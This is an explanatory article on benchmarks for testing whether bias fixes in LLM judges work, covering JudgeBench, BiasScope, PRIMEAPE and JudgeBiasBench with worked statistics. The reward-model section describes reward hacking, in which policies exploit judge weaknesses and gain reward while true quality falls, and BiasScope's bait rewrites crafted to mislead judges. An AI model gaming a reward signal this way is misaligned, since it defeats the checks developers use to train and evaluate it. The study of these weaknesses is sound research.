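# Benchmarks for testing whether fixes for bias in LLM judges work

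## How an LLM judge's bias is fixed and how the fix is tested

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models, either by scoring a single answer or by picking the better of two. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures compare an answer with a reference text, which works poorly on open-ended tasks where many answers are acceptable. LLM judges now rank chatbots on benchmarks, monitor commercial products and supply the training signal for new models.

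LLM judges also have biases. A judge may favour the longer answer, the one with headings and bold type, or the one it reads first. Developers try to remove these biases with bias fixes, such as changing the judge's instructions, combining several verdicts or retraining the model. Testing whether a fix worked requires a meta-evaluation benchmark, which is a test set for evaluating the judge itself.

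### What a judge takes in and gives back

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees a question and one answer and returns a grade, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, it sees a question and two answers and returns "A", "B" or, in some set-ups, "tie". The format determines how testers can check the judge. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* explains that a tester can treat a pairwise choice as a yes-or-no task and count the correct verdicts. The other common measure, correlation with human scores, is harder to interpret, because a judge that scores every answer one point higher than the human graders do still correlates perfectly with them.

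*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, distinguishes generative from discriminative judges. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. It can be an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt, so its owner can change its behaviour by editing the prompt. A discriminative judge is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to output only a numerical score for an answer to a given instruction. Its makers compare two answers by scoring each separately and taking the higher, so the order of the answers cannot affect the result. This kind of judge has no written judging instructions to edit, so fixing it usually means changing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

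### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, samples answers. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes answers with higher rewards more likely. A simple rule can supply the reward for a sum with a known result. When no rule can check the answer, developers often ask an LLM judge to compare it with a reference. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines this situation. A discriminative judge that supplies rewards is a reward model.

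A judge that is wrong on fairly few items can still do a lot of damage, because the training update can give a large weight to the only accepted answer in a group. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and the policy samples eight answers. If the judge accepts seven, each of them gets a weight of about +0.4. If it accepts only one, that answer gets about +2.6. On a hard prompt, the only accepted answer may well be a wrong one that exploits a weakness of the judge, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* notes that difficulty raises the value of a successful exploit.

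Reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, where a developer samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Bias in the reward model then distorts which answer is kept but doesn't change the policy.

### Bias and error

A wrong verdict can come from two sources, and Zhou and colleagues separate them with a short formulation. Let J be the judge's verdict, given an instruction I, a set of responses R and a context C, meaning whatever surrounds the responses when the judge reads them. Let Q₁ and Q₂ stand for how well two responses carry out the task. Ideally the verdict depends on quality alone:

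J(I, R, C) = f(Q₁, Q₂)

Real judges also react to attributes Z of the responses that have no bearing on the task, such as tone, length or formatting, and to cues in the context:

J(I, R, C) = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)

Judgment bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C changes and the Qs stay fixed. Judgment error is a failure to estimate Q correctly because the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, not because an irrelevant feature influenced it.

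One of the paper's examples of an error asks for the square root of 36. One response gives 6. The other gives 7 and adds that 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers the second has missed a false statement, and nothing about the style of the response explains the slip. For bias, the paper offers a pair in which one response states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the other states the reverse "according to" an invented reference work on numeric hierarchy. A judge that gets the bare comparison right and changes its verdict once the citation appears has a bias towards authority. (JudgeBiasBench covers twelve such types.)

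Nobody can tell from a single wrong verdict which of the two happened. Telling them apart takes a second verdict on the same pair without the suspect feature, and a known right answer to check both verdicts against. Zhou and colleagues complain that earlier work often labelled plain errors, including cases like the square root, as bias. CALM, one of the frameworks they criticise, compared verdicts with and without an added feature, but it checked only whether the two matched, not whether the first was right.

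The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because a warning about fake citations will not help a judge that can't do the arithmetic needed to check an answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) base their case for prompt-based fixes on the hypothesis that a biased judge already has the knowledge to evaluate fairly but doesn't use it by default, so a reminder may be enough. This is their reply to earlier research, which argued that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In practice, lack of knowledge and failure to use it probably mix, because a judge should be easiest to sway where it is unsure of the answer.

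The formulation also assumes that someone has decided what belongs in Q and what belongs in Z, which can depend on the task. Headings add nothing to a comparison of two decimals, but they can help the reader of a long set of instructions, and a judge that rewards them there may be right.

### Kinds of fix

Most fixes belong to one of these kinds:

- Prompt instructions warn the judge about a bias, ask it to reason step by step before the verdict, or have it criticise its first verdict and decide again.
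- Rubric changes rewrite the criteria that tell the judge what to reward.
- A position swap asks the judge twice, with the two answers in opposite order, and accepts only a consistent verdict.
- Voting takes the majority verdict of several runs or several models.
- Retraining changes the judge's weights, for instance with examples in which the worse answer carries the attractive feature.

Each fix corrects some biases and misses others. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) records a tie whenever a judge's verdicts differ between the two orders of a position swap. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, which removes the bias from its verdicts but leaves no information about which answer is better. The rule doesn't correct a bias toward longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

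Rubrics help most where the original instructions were vague. The Chrome for Developers tutorial *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* warns against asking a judge whether a motto is "good" without defining the word, and recommends detailed scoring guidelines with examples of a pass and a fail. Soumik's rubric has the judge score five criteria from 1 to 5, including accuracy and completeness, but the judge gives its verdict separately and may use or ignore those scores.

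Voting among judges only removes mistakes that the judges do not share. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, and make mistakes independently, reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same items, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore proposes discounting the opinions of judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Google's guidance on auditing judges, reported in October in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), also recommends using at least two different models, repeating runs on the same output, and comparing the judges with human experts.

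Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) note in their survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, that fixes may also introduce new biases or limit how well a judge generalizes. Yin and colleagues found an example of limited generalization. A separate detector model trained to spot four kinds of bias lowered the judges' accuracy in five of nine trials on other kinds.

### Four questions a test can ask

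A test of a fix can check whether the judge picks the right answer, ignores an irrelevant change, or stays stable when its prompt is reworded, or whether a policy trained on it improves. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

An answer-key benchmark contains items for which one answer is known to be better and counts how often the judge picks it. The score is easy to read, but it doesn't separate bias from error, and an unbalanced test set can inflate it. Google's guidance, as Lagonsin reports it, warns about this inflation. If 95 of 100 answers in a test set are sound, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human experts 95% of the time but misses all five faulty answers. A chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that the two sets of labels would reach by chance, so this judge would score zero.

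A bias probe changes one feature of an item, such as length, while keeping the quality fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes. It isolates bias much better than an answer key does, but only for the features its designers thought of. It can also mislead if the worse answer always has the feature. A judge that has learned to penalize every long answer will then get a perfect score, even though its fix has overcorrected, replacing a bias toward long answers with a bias against them. A mirrored test guards against this by putting the feature on the better answer as often as on the worse one.

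A stable judge should give the same verdicts when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. If it doesn't, an improvement after a rewrite may be due more to chance differences in wording than to the fix. Instructions can also interfere with one another. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged an answer that encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. The model found a violation when it checked the answer against only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the answer against the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document that contains the same rule. Every judge in the study became less consistent as the ruleset grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Retraining and clearer rules helped, but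 prompts for structured reasoning did not help reliably. This matters for rubric fixes because the easiest way to repair a rubric is to add another rule.

Stability alone proves little, however, because a judge that always answers "A" is perfectly stable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) therefore evaluates judges on agreement and bias as well as consistency.

Testing whether a policy improves comes closest to answering what a developer wants to know before training, but it is the most expensive test because it requires a training run. It also requires a second measure of quality, because the judge that supplied the rewards cannot be used to check them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports one set of runs in which policies trained against small judges all ended up with very high rewards from those judges. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b,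 served as the gold standard and scored the same policies. When the training judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the gold-standard score fell very low while the reward kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first did better, but they also degraded as training went on. The gold standard is itself an LLM judge, so its scores would not reveal any bias it shares with the training judges.

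Tests that need less compute cannot replace such a run, because they give the judge answers chosen in advance rather than answers the policy samples during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* states that training strengthens a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. A probe measures whether the judge rewards a pattern but not whether the policy samples it.

### A before-and-after test on 200 items

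Most evidence for a bias fix comes from comparing the judge's accuracy on the same set of items before and after the fix. For example, researchers might have a judge that is biased toward long answers and a constructed set of 200 pairs, each with a known better answer. They would run the judge on the pairs, add a sentence to the prompt that warns against rewarding length, and run it again.

| | Right after the fix | Wrong after the fix | Total |
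|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the fix | 116 | 14 | 130 |
| Wrong before the fix | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 65% to 73%, a gain of 8 points. To see whether chance could explain it, a tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 44 items whose verdict went from right to wrong or back. The other 156 carry no information about the difference. If the fix had no real effect on accuracy, each of the 44 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and about 22 would fall on each side. The test measures how far the actual split of 30 to 14 lies from an even one:

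χ² = (|30 − 14| − 1)² / (30 + 14) = 225 / 44 = 5.1

The 1 in the numerator is the continuity correction, which adjusts for using the smooth χ² curve to approximate whole-number counts. With one degree of freedom, 5.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so if the fix had no effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur in roughly one test in fifty. The test requires reusing the same items, which is why Soumik kept the same 400 for every judge and every fix. Two separate samples of 200 with the same accuracies would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

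So the gain is probably real, but it is a net figure. The fix also introduced 14 new mistakes, affecting more than a tenth of the verdicts that the judge used to get right. Accuracy would rise by the same 8 points if a fix corrected 16 verdicts and introduced no mistakes, or if it corrected 60 and introduced 44, although McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.14 in the second case. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the accuracies before and after the fix alone.

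The number of new mistakes matters less than what they have in common. Suppose the worse answer is longer in 100 of the pairs and the better answer is longer in the other 100, and that all 30 corrections fall in the first group and all 14 new mistakes in the second. If the judge got 48 pairs right in the first group and 82 in the second before the fix, it gets 78 and 68 right afterwards. It has gone from favouring long answers to disfavouring them, though by a smaller margin. The 8-point gain in accuracy depends on the test set's even mix of the two groups. In a workload where the better answer is longer 70% of the time, the same fix would lower accuracy by just under a point.

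Corrected and broken verdicts can sometimes be counted from published results too. Yin and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, on 500 pairs in which the wrong answer came with fabricated citations. A warning about authority bias raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, a net gain of 59 items. The warning corrected 62 of the 106 wrong verdicts, so it must have broken three correct ones. That ratio looks much better than 30 against 14. But the wrong answer had the citations in every pair, so a judge that had begun to distrust all citations, including genuine ones, would have done just as well. Only a mirrored test, with the citations on the correct answer, could rule that out.

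Another way to look for new mistakes is to use a separate test set. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the AI products of MagicSchool, a company that serves schools. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' flags pointed to a real failure. The team softened the rubrics, chose a judge model for each task and required every repeated run to agree before raising a flag. These changes raised the share to 49%. Since a judge that never flags anything would also raise no false alarms, the team kept a second set of egregious failures, and the repaired judges caught all of them. That set cannot show whether the judges miss milder failures, which a softened rubric would be most likely to let through.

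## JudgeBench: pairs of answers with a checkable right choice

Many early benchmarks for LLM judges scored a judge on how often it picked the same answer that people preferred. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) argued that human preference is a poor answer key for hard questions. Crowdworkers can tell which of two replies to "What is a bomb?" reads better, but few of them can check a proof or trace a program in the time they have. They may then choose the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer, and a judge with the same weakness would earn a high score.

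Tan and colleagues therefore rank the criteria for a good answer. An answer must first follow the instruction and then be correct, and style matters only when two answers are equal on both counts. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but loses to "Barcelona", which is wrong but tries to answer the question. JudgeBench tests correctness, the criterion that crowdworkers find hardest to check.

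### Building the pairs

Tan and colleagues start from existing sets of hard questions that come with the right answers and a program for checking them. They turn each question into a pair in four steps:

1. They sample several answers to the question from one strong model, which for the main set was OpenAI's GPT-4o.
2. They grade every answer with the checking program.
3. They discard the question if all the answers are right or all are wrong.
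4. They pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

One question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel. Both answers apply the same standard formula, but one mistakenly uses the total output power in place of the signal power and gets 0.79 bits instead of 0.5. A judge has to notice this error to choose correctly.

Checking programs sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format, so a judge could pick out the "wrong" answer by its layout alone. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, grade the answers again and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program.

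JudgeBench takes both answers in a pair from the same model. Different models phrase and lay out their answers differently, and a judge might choose on that basis. The weaker model's mistakes might also be too easy to spot, and judges tend to favour answers from their own model. Two answers from one model look more alike, which leaves the judge with less to go on besides content, but they still differ in form. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the two answers are within about 15% of each other in length in only 169 of the 350 pairs.

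Using one model to write the pairs puts that model at a disadvantage as a judge, because the pairs come from questions it answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues measured this with a second set of 270 pairs written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own.

The main set has 350 pairs. Of these, 154 test knowledge with college-level exam questions from the MMLU-Pro dataset. Another 98 test reasoning and 56 test mathematics, all with questions from LiveBench. The remaining 42 test coding with questions from LiveCodeBench.

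### Scoring and results

JudgeBench uses a position swap, so the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. The judge gets credit for a pair if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Two ties, or a different winner in each order, count as wrong.

Under this rule, a judge that guessed at random on each reading would score 25%, the share of pairs it would get right both times. The 50% that Tan and colleagues mark as random guessing fits only a judge that picks arbitrarily but keeps its pick when the order changes. A score near 50% can also come from a judge that identifies the right answer in half the pairs and picks whichever answer comes first in the rest.

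In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. Most models fine-tuned as judges did worse, and five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Only models trained to reason at length before answering did clearly better, led by OpenAI's o3-mini.

Judges have improved a great deal since then. Li and colleagues ran the 350 pairs in September 2026, showing each pair in one order. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran them in both orders and averaged the results.

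| Judge | JudgeBench score | Treatment of the two orders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% | Must be right in both | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Must be right in both | Tan and colleagues |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | Must be right in both | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | One order only | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | One order only | Li and colleagues |
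| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | Averaged over both | Subramanian |

The newer scores come from more lenient rules, which can raise a weak judge's score considerably. Kev-4B, a small open model in Subramanian's study, scored 66.6% on average but changed 38.6% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Under the original rule, it could not have scored above 61.4%. The rule change explains little of the progress among the best judges. GPT-6 Astra made 24 mistakes in one order. Even if it made another 24 in the other order, all on different pairs, it would still score 86% under the original rule.

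### What the score says about a bias fix

Models seem to make most of their mistakes on JudgeBench because they can't solve the questions. When Tan and colleagues asked models to solve the questions themselves, the results were close to their scores as judges. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The match was looser within subjects, and every model they tried was better at solving coding questions than at judging answers to them. Subramanian found similar evidence with 14 decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. When he gave them a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6 and asked whether each response agreed with it, 11 of the 14 reached 90% or more, including one that had scored 69% without the reference, so those 11 had mainly lacked the solution.

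JudgeBench is useful for checking whether a bias fix has damaged a judge's reasoning. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when it could reason before its verdict and 84.4% when it could not. A fix that cut the judge's reasoning short, or distracted it with warnings about style, could cause a similar drop in score.

A JudgeBench score cannot show that a bias has gone, because it counts errors caused by bias together with other errors. Two of Subramanian's decision models, Jev 1.14 and pplx-decider 1.2, had similar JudgeBench scores, 82.3% and 81.1%. But style affected them differently when he ran them on RM-Bench, which presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate styles. Jev's accuracy was 9 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. For pplx-decider the drop was 17 points.

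Length bias is particularly hard to see in the total score. Li and colleagues report that the longer answer is correct in half of the pairs whose answers differ clearly in length. A fix could therefore overcorrect without changing the total score.

A judge can also be nearly free of a bias and still be inaccurate. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares numerical representations of texts. Across several benchmarks, the judge picked the longer answer 47.6% of the time, so it had almost no length preference, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was only 47.5%.

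### Sampling error

With 350 pairs, chance moves the score by several points. For a judge with true accuracy p on questions of this kind, the standard error of the score on n pairs is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A judge that scores 80% on the 350 pairs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so its 95% margin is about 4.2 points either way. The margin is 5.2 points for a judge at 50% and 2.7 for one at 93%. On the 42 coding pairs, a judge at 80% has a margin of 12 points, which is too wide to support most claims about how a fix affects one subject.

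McNemar's test compares verdicts on the same pairs before and after a fix, and its precision depends on how many verdicts the fix changes. The table gives the smallest net change that is significant at the 5% level, with the continuity correction. The last column gives the smallest real change that a test of 350 pairs would detect four times out of five.

| Verdicts that change | Smallest significant net change | Real change detected 80% of the time |
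|---|---|---|
| 18 (5%) | 10 pairs, 2.9 points | about 4 points |
| 35 (10%) | 13 pairs, 3.7 points | about 5 points |
| 70 (20%) | 18 pairs, 5.1 points | about 7 points |

The minimum is six changed verdicts that all go the same way, or 1.7 points. Li and colleagues' comparison of GPT-6 Astra with an earlier version of Jev illustrates the precision in practice. The two judges disagreed on 69 pairs, and the 14.6-point gap between them had a 95% interval from 10.3 to 18.9.

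These limits make it hard to show that a fix improves a strong judge. GPT-6 Astra gave only 24 wrong verdicts, so a fix would have to correct a quarter of them, without making any correct verdict wrong, to reach statistical significance. Harm is easier to detect because 326 correct verdicts could become wrong, but a fix that lowered the score by 3 points would still often go unnoticed. An unchanged JudgeBench score therefore rules out a large loss of reasoning ability but not a small one. Adding the 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet would shrink the margins of error by about a quarter.

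### BiasScope: a search for unlisted biases

Bias probes cover only the features their designers thought of. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other features, using a second language model they call the teacher. Their system starts from seven known biases, including biases towards length, authority and emotional tone.

The teacher takes pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark with an answer key, and rewrites each worse answer to appeal to a bias picked at random from the list. It is told to keep the answer wrong. The judge under study then picks a winner and explains its choice. If it picks the rewritten answer, BiasScope asks it for a longer justification, which reveals more about why it chose that answer. The teacher reads these justifications, names the biases it finds and merges similar ones.

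Each new candidate bias is then tested on all 620 pairs from JudgeBench's two sets. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to that bias. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the candidate joins the list, and the cycle begins again, up to four times.

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven small open models. The number of confirmed biases ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They include preferences for novelty, for formal language and for answers that offer concrete steps even where caution would be better. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest mistakes.

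The counts of confirmed biases are less reliable than the overall effect, because any rise in the error rate is enough to confirm a bias. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" (roughly, accepting bad advice because it comes with ethical caveats) was confirmed when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three verdicts. The error rate on the unmodified pairs varied by as much between rounds. Some entries also overlap, such as "educational value bias" and "educational bias" in the list for Qwen3-8B.

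Length may also account for much of the effect. The rewritten RewardBench answers were about 30% longer than the originals and raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points on average. After Lai and colleagues cut the answers back to the original length, only 2.2 points of that increase remained. They take the remaining increase as evidence that length is not the main cause. But the cuts also removed some of the material that carried the other biases, so the comparison can't show how much length and the other biases each contributed.

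A rewrite could also turn a wrong answer into a right one by accident. To check, Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the final answers within each pair. It found that both answers were the same in 8.5% of the rewritten pairs they sampled, against 6.6% of the originals, so accidental corrections explain little. If GPT-OSS-120B is right, though, 40 of the 610 original JudgeBench pairs it examined have no correct choice, and some of the best judges' remaining mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

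Lai and colleagues also used the biases they found to design a fix. They rewrote the rejected answers in a set of training preferences and retrained two judges on the result. The error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for a Mistral model and from 21.5% to 20.3% for a Llama model. On the safety questions, the error rate rose for both models, from 13.6% to 20.2% for the Mistral model.

This work produced a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The teacher generated ten biased versions of each of the 620 pairs, and Lai and colleagues kept the 1,341 that misled the model Qwen3-32B whichever answer came first. Four annotators then checked these, and the team removed 163 pairs whose two answers agreed, leaving 1,178. The new wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than the old ones, so length plays a smaller part here.

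| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average rise is 25.9 points. The ten biases came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, but they also misled much larger ones. These error rates do not measure how often such biases decide a verdict in ordinary use, because every pair was selected for having already misled a judge. The bait is always on the wrong answer, so JudgeBench-Pro cannot detect overcorrection.

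Despite these reservations, BiasScope is good evidence that a fixed list of biases is incomplete. It finds more biases when it searches more data. In a single round on a quarter of RM-Bench, it confirmed 12 biases in a Mistral model, and on all of RM-Bench it confirmed 27.

### PRIMEAPE: five criteria and seven languages

JudgeBench covers only English questions with a checkable answer, and gives one verdict per pair. Many of the questions judges handle in practice have no such answer. For these cases, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) returned to human preference, but asked for far more detail than earlier sets had. Its 2,205 pairs are in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, a trained annotator chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each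 choice. The answers come from five models, so they vary in style in a way that JudgeBench's pairs do not.

The task was hard for the twelve judges tested, all models from 2024 and 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotators on 68.8% of the choices. Always giving the most common label for each criterion and language would have achieved 66.0%, largely because annotators called most pairs a tie on safety and truthfulness, which judges tend not to do. A majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than Gemini alone.

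The human choices also give a baseline for length bias. The judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%, so most of the judges' apparent tendency to pick longer answers matches human preference. A fix that pushed a judge down to 50% would overcorrect by about ten points. The judges' excess over the human rate ranged from 1.4 points on relevance to 6.5 on naturalness. In Hindi, the judges chose the longer answer less often than the annotators did, so a warning against length that suits English could make a judge worse in Hindi.

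Reading a judge's explanations can't replace checking its verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' written reasons without the question or the answers, and asked which answer the reasons supported. When the verdict was wrong, 87% of the reasons still clearly supported it. A developer who reviewed the explanations after a fix would therefore find them coherent whether or not the bias remained.

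PRIMEAPE is detailed, but its samples are small. Each language other than English has only 19 or 20 instructions, and Spanish has only 86 comparisons. At 60% agreement, 86 independent comparisons would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The true margin is probably wider because several comparisons share each instruction. Only one annotator labelled each pair, with a later review, so the rate of disagreement between annotators is unknown.

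## JudgeBiasBench: adding a misleading feature and counting changed verdicts

Unlike JudgeBench, JudgeBiasBench includes a second version of each answer pair, with a misleading feature added. The judge compares the original answers, then compares them again after a change that favours the worse answer for an irrelevant reason. If the judge is right the first time and wrong the second, the irrelevant feature is the likely cause. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 existing judges this way, then used the benchmark to evaluate their own retraining method.

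### Two earlier bias probes

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, an automated test for twelve biases. A language model changes an answer or the judge's instructions, for instance by adding an invented book citation, and the judge compares the two answers again. The main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same, whether or not they were right.

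CALM does have a useful control, in which Ye and colleagues asked each judge for a second verdict on unchanged pairs to see how often verdicts differ by chance. On a set of preference pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated its verdict 91.5% of the time, so 8.5% of its verdicts changed with nothing added to the pairs.

EvalBiasBench, from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), has an answer key and 80 items covering six biases. In every item, the worse answer has the tempting feature. In one group of items, the user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text. The better answer asks for the text, and the worse one summarizes a text that does not exist. Each bias has 12 to 17 items, so one item can move the score for that bias by 6 to 8 points.

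JudgeBiasBench has 4,504 pairs and combines CALM's before-and-after comparison with an answer key. It covers generative and discriminative judges, whereas CALM covered only generative ones. Zhou and colleagues left out two types of bias from the earlier lists, overlooking logical fallacies and preferring familiar knowledge, because they regard these as judgment errors rather than biases.

### Building the pairs

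The pairs come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large dataset in which people marked the better of two answers to an instruction. Zhou and colleagues sorted twelve bias types into four groups and drew 500 pairs for each type.

| Group | Bias type | Change that favours the worse answer | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length | It becomes longer | 291 |
| | Authority | It gains citations or references to authorities | 380 |
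| | Beauty | It gains attractive formatting | 304 |
| | Assertiveness | It sounds more certain | 351 |
| | Sycophancy | It agrees with or flatters the user | 295 |
| | Sentiment | It takes on an emotional tone | 397 |
| | Concreteness | It gains figures and technical terms | 362 |
| Context | Bandwagon | The prompt states that most people prefer it | 500 |
| | Superficial reflection | It comes second, after the words "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" | 500 |
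| Presentation | Position | It moves from second place to first | 500 |
| Diversity | Gender | The better answer opens with a statement such as "I am a woman" | 327 |
| | Race | The better answer opens with a statement such as "I am black" | 297 |

For the seven types of superficial quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers. It adds the feature to the worse answer, weakens or removes it in the better one, and is told to change nothing else. For every type except length, the worse answer could be at most twice as long as the better one before rewriting. Zhou and colleagues took this limit from Park and colleagues, who found that length begins to sway judges beyond that ratio.

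A rewrite can accidentally change the substance of an answer, so Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the two answers in each pair again for the nine bias types that alter the answers' text. They kept a pair only if Gemini chose the same answer as the human annotators. This filter removed about a third of the 4,500 pairs, including 42% of those testing length bias.

The filter probably removes some valid pairs along with the spoiled ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself an LLM judge, so it can disagree with the human label because the added feature has misled it. Removing those pairs discards the most useful tests of bias, so the benchmark may underestimate any bias that the tested judges share with Gemini.

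Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the filtered pairs, spread over the seven rewritten types. They found that the rewrite had added the intended feature in 95 pairs and preserved the order of quality in 97. With a sample of this size, the true share of pairs with the right order could be from about 91% to 99%. The students saw the original label, which may have nudged them towards agreeing with it.

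### The bias sensitivity rate

Zhou and colleagues' main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, or BSR:

BSR = pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it / pairs judged correctly before the change

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs, and 384 of those verdicts turned wrong after the change. Its rate is 384 / 3,777 = 10.2%, with a 95% interval from 9.3% to 11.2%. Pairs that the judge got wrong from the start do not enter the calculation, so plain ignorance does not raise the rate. (For an overall rate, Zhou and colleagues weight each bias type by its number of pairs, so some published rates differ slightly from this simple division.)

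The rate leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude corrected 291 of its 727 wrong verdicts after the misleading feature was added, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. The rate also doesn't adjust for chance variation, which CALM measures by repeating verdicts and which may explain some of Claude's 384 new mistakes. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but incidental changes in wording during a rewrite can still alter its verdict.

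The published counts make it possible to look at both directions. In this table, the last column follows from the counts.

| Judge | Accuracy before | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 47.6% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | 46.1% |
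| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | 68.9% |

The last two judges are reward models, tested on the 3,004 pairs from the nine bias types that apply to them. Both would score about 83% on an ordinary accuracy test, but one has twice the bias sensitivity of the other. Adding the misleading feature also narrowed the average gap between their scores for the better and worse answers, by 7% for the Skywork model and 36% for the other. Such a difference between equally accurate judges is the best argument for running a bias probe alongside an answer-key benchmark.

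For the Skywork model, new mistakes and corrections nearly balance. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.056, so the model's 11.4% may not reflect any overall pull towards the misleading features. Opposite effects from different bias types could still cancel out in that total. Attractive formatting turned 20.4% of the model's correct verdicts wrong, compared with only 3.6% for citations.

Judges differ greatly in which biases affect them. Added figures and technical terms overturned 1.7% of Claude's correct verdicts and 75.1% of those of Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging. Length, position and formatting misled most judges. General models that reason before giving a verdict tended to do better than small models fine-tuned as judges. None of the models is more recent than 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best judges.

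The reward models did badly on the two identity types, with rates of 15% to 35% for gender and 18% to 55% for race. Zhou and colleagues see these results as a sign of discriminatory associations. But a sentence like "I am a woman" is out of place at the start of most answers, and a judge might mark the answer down for that reason. A neutral sentence in the same position, such as "I am a resident of this city", would have served as a control.

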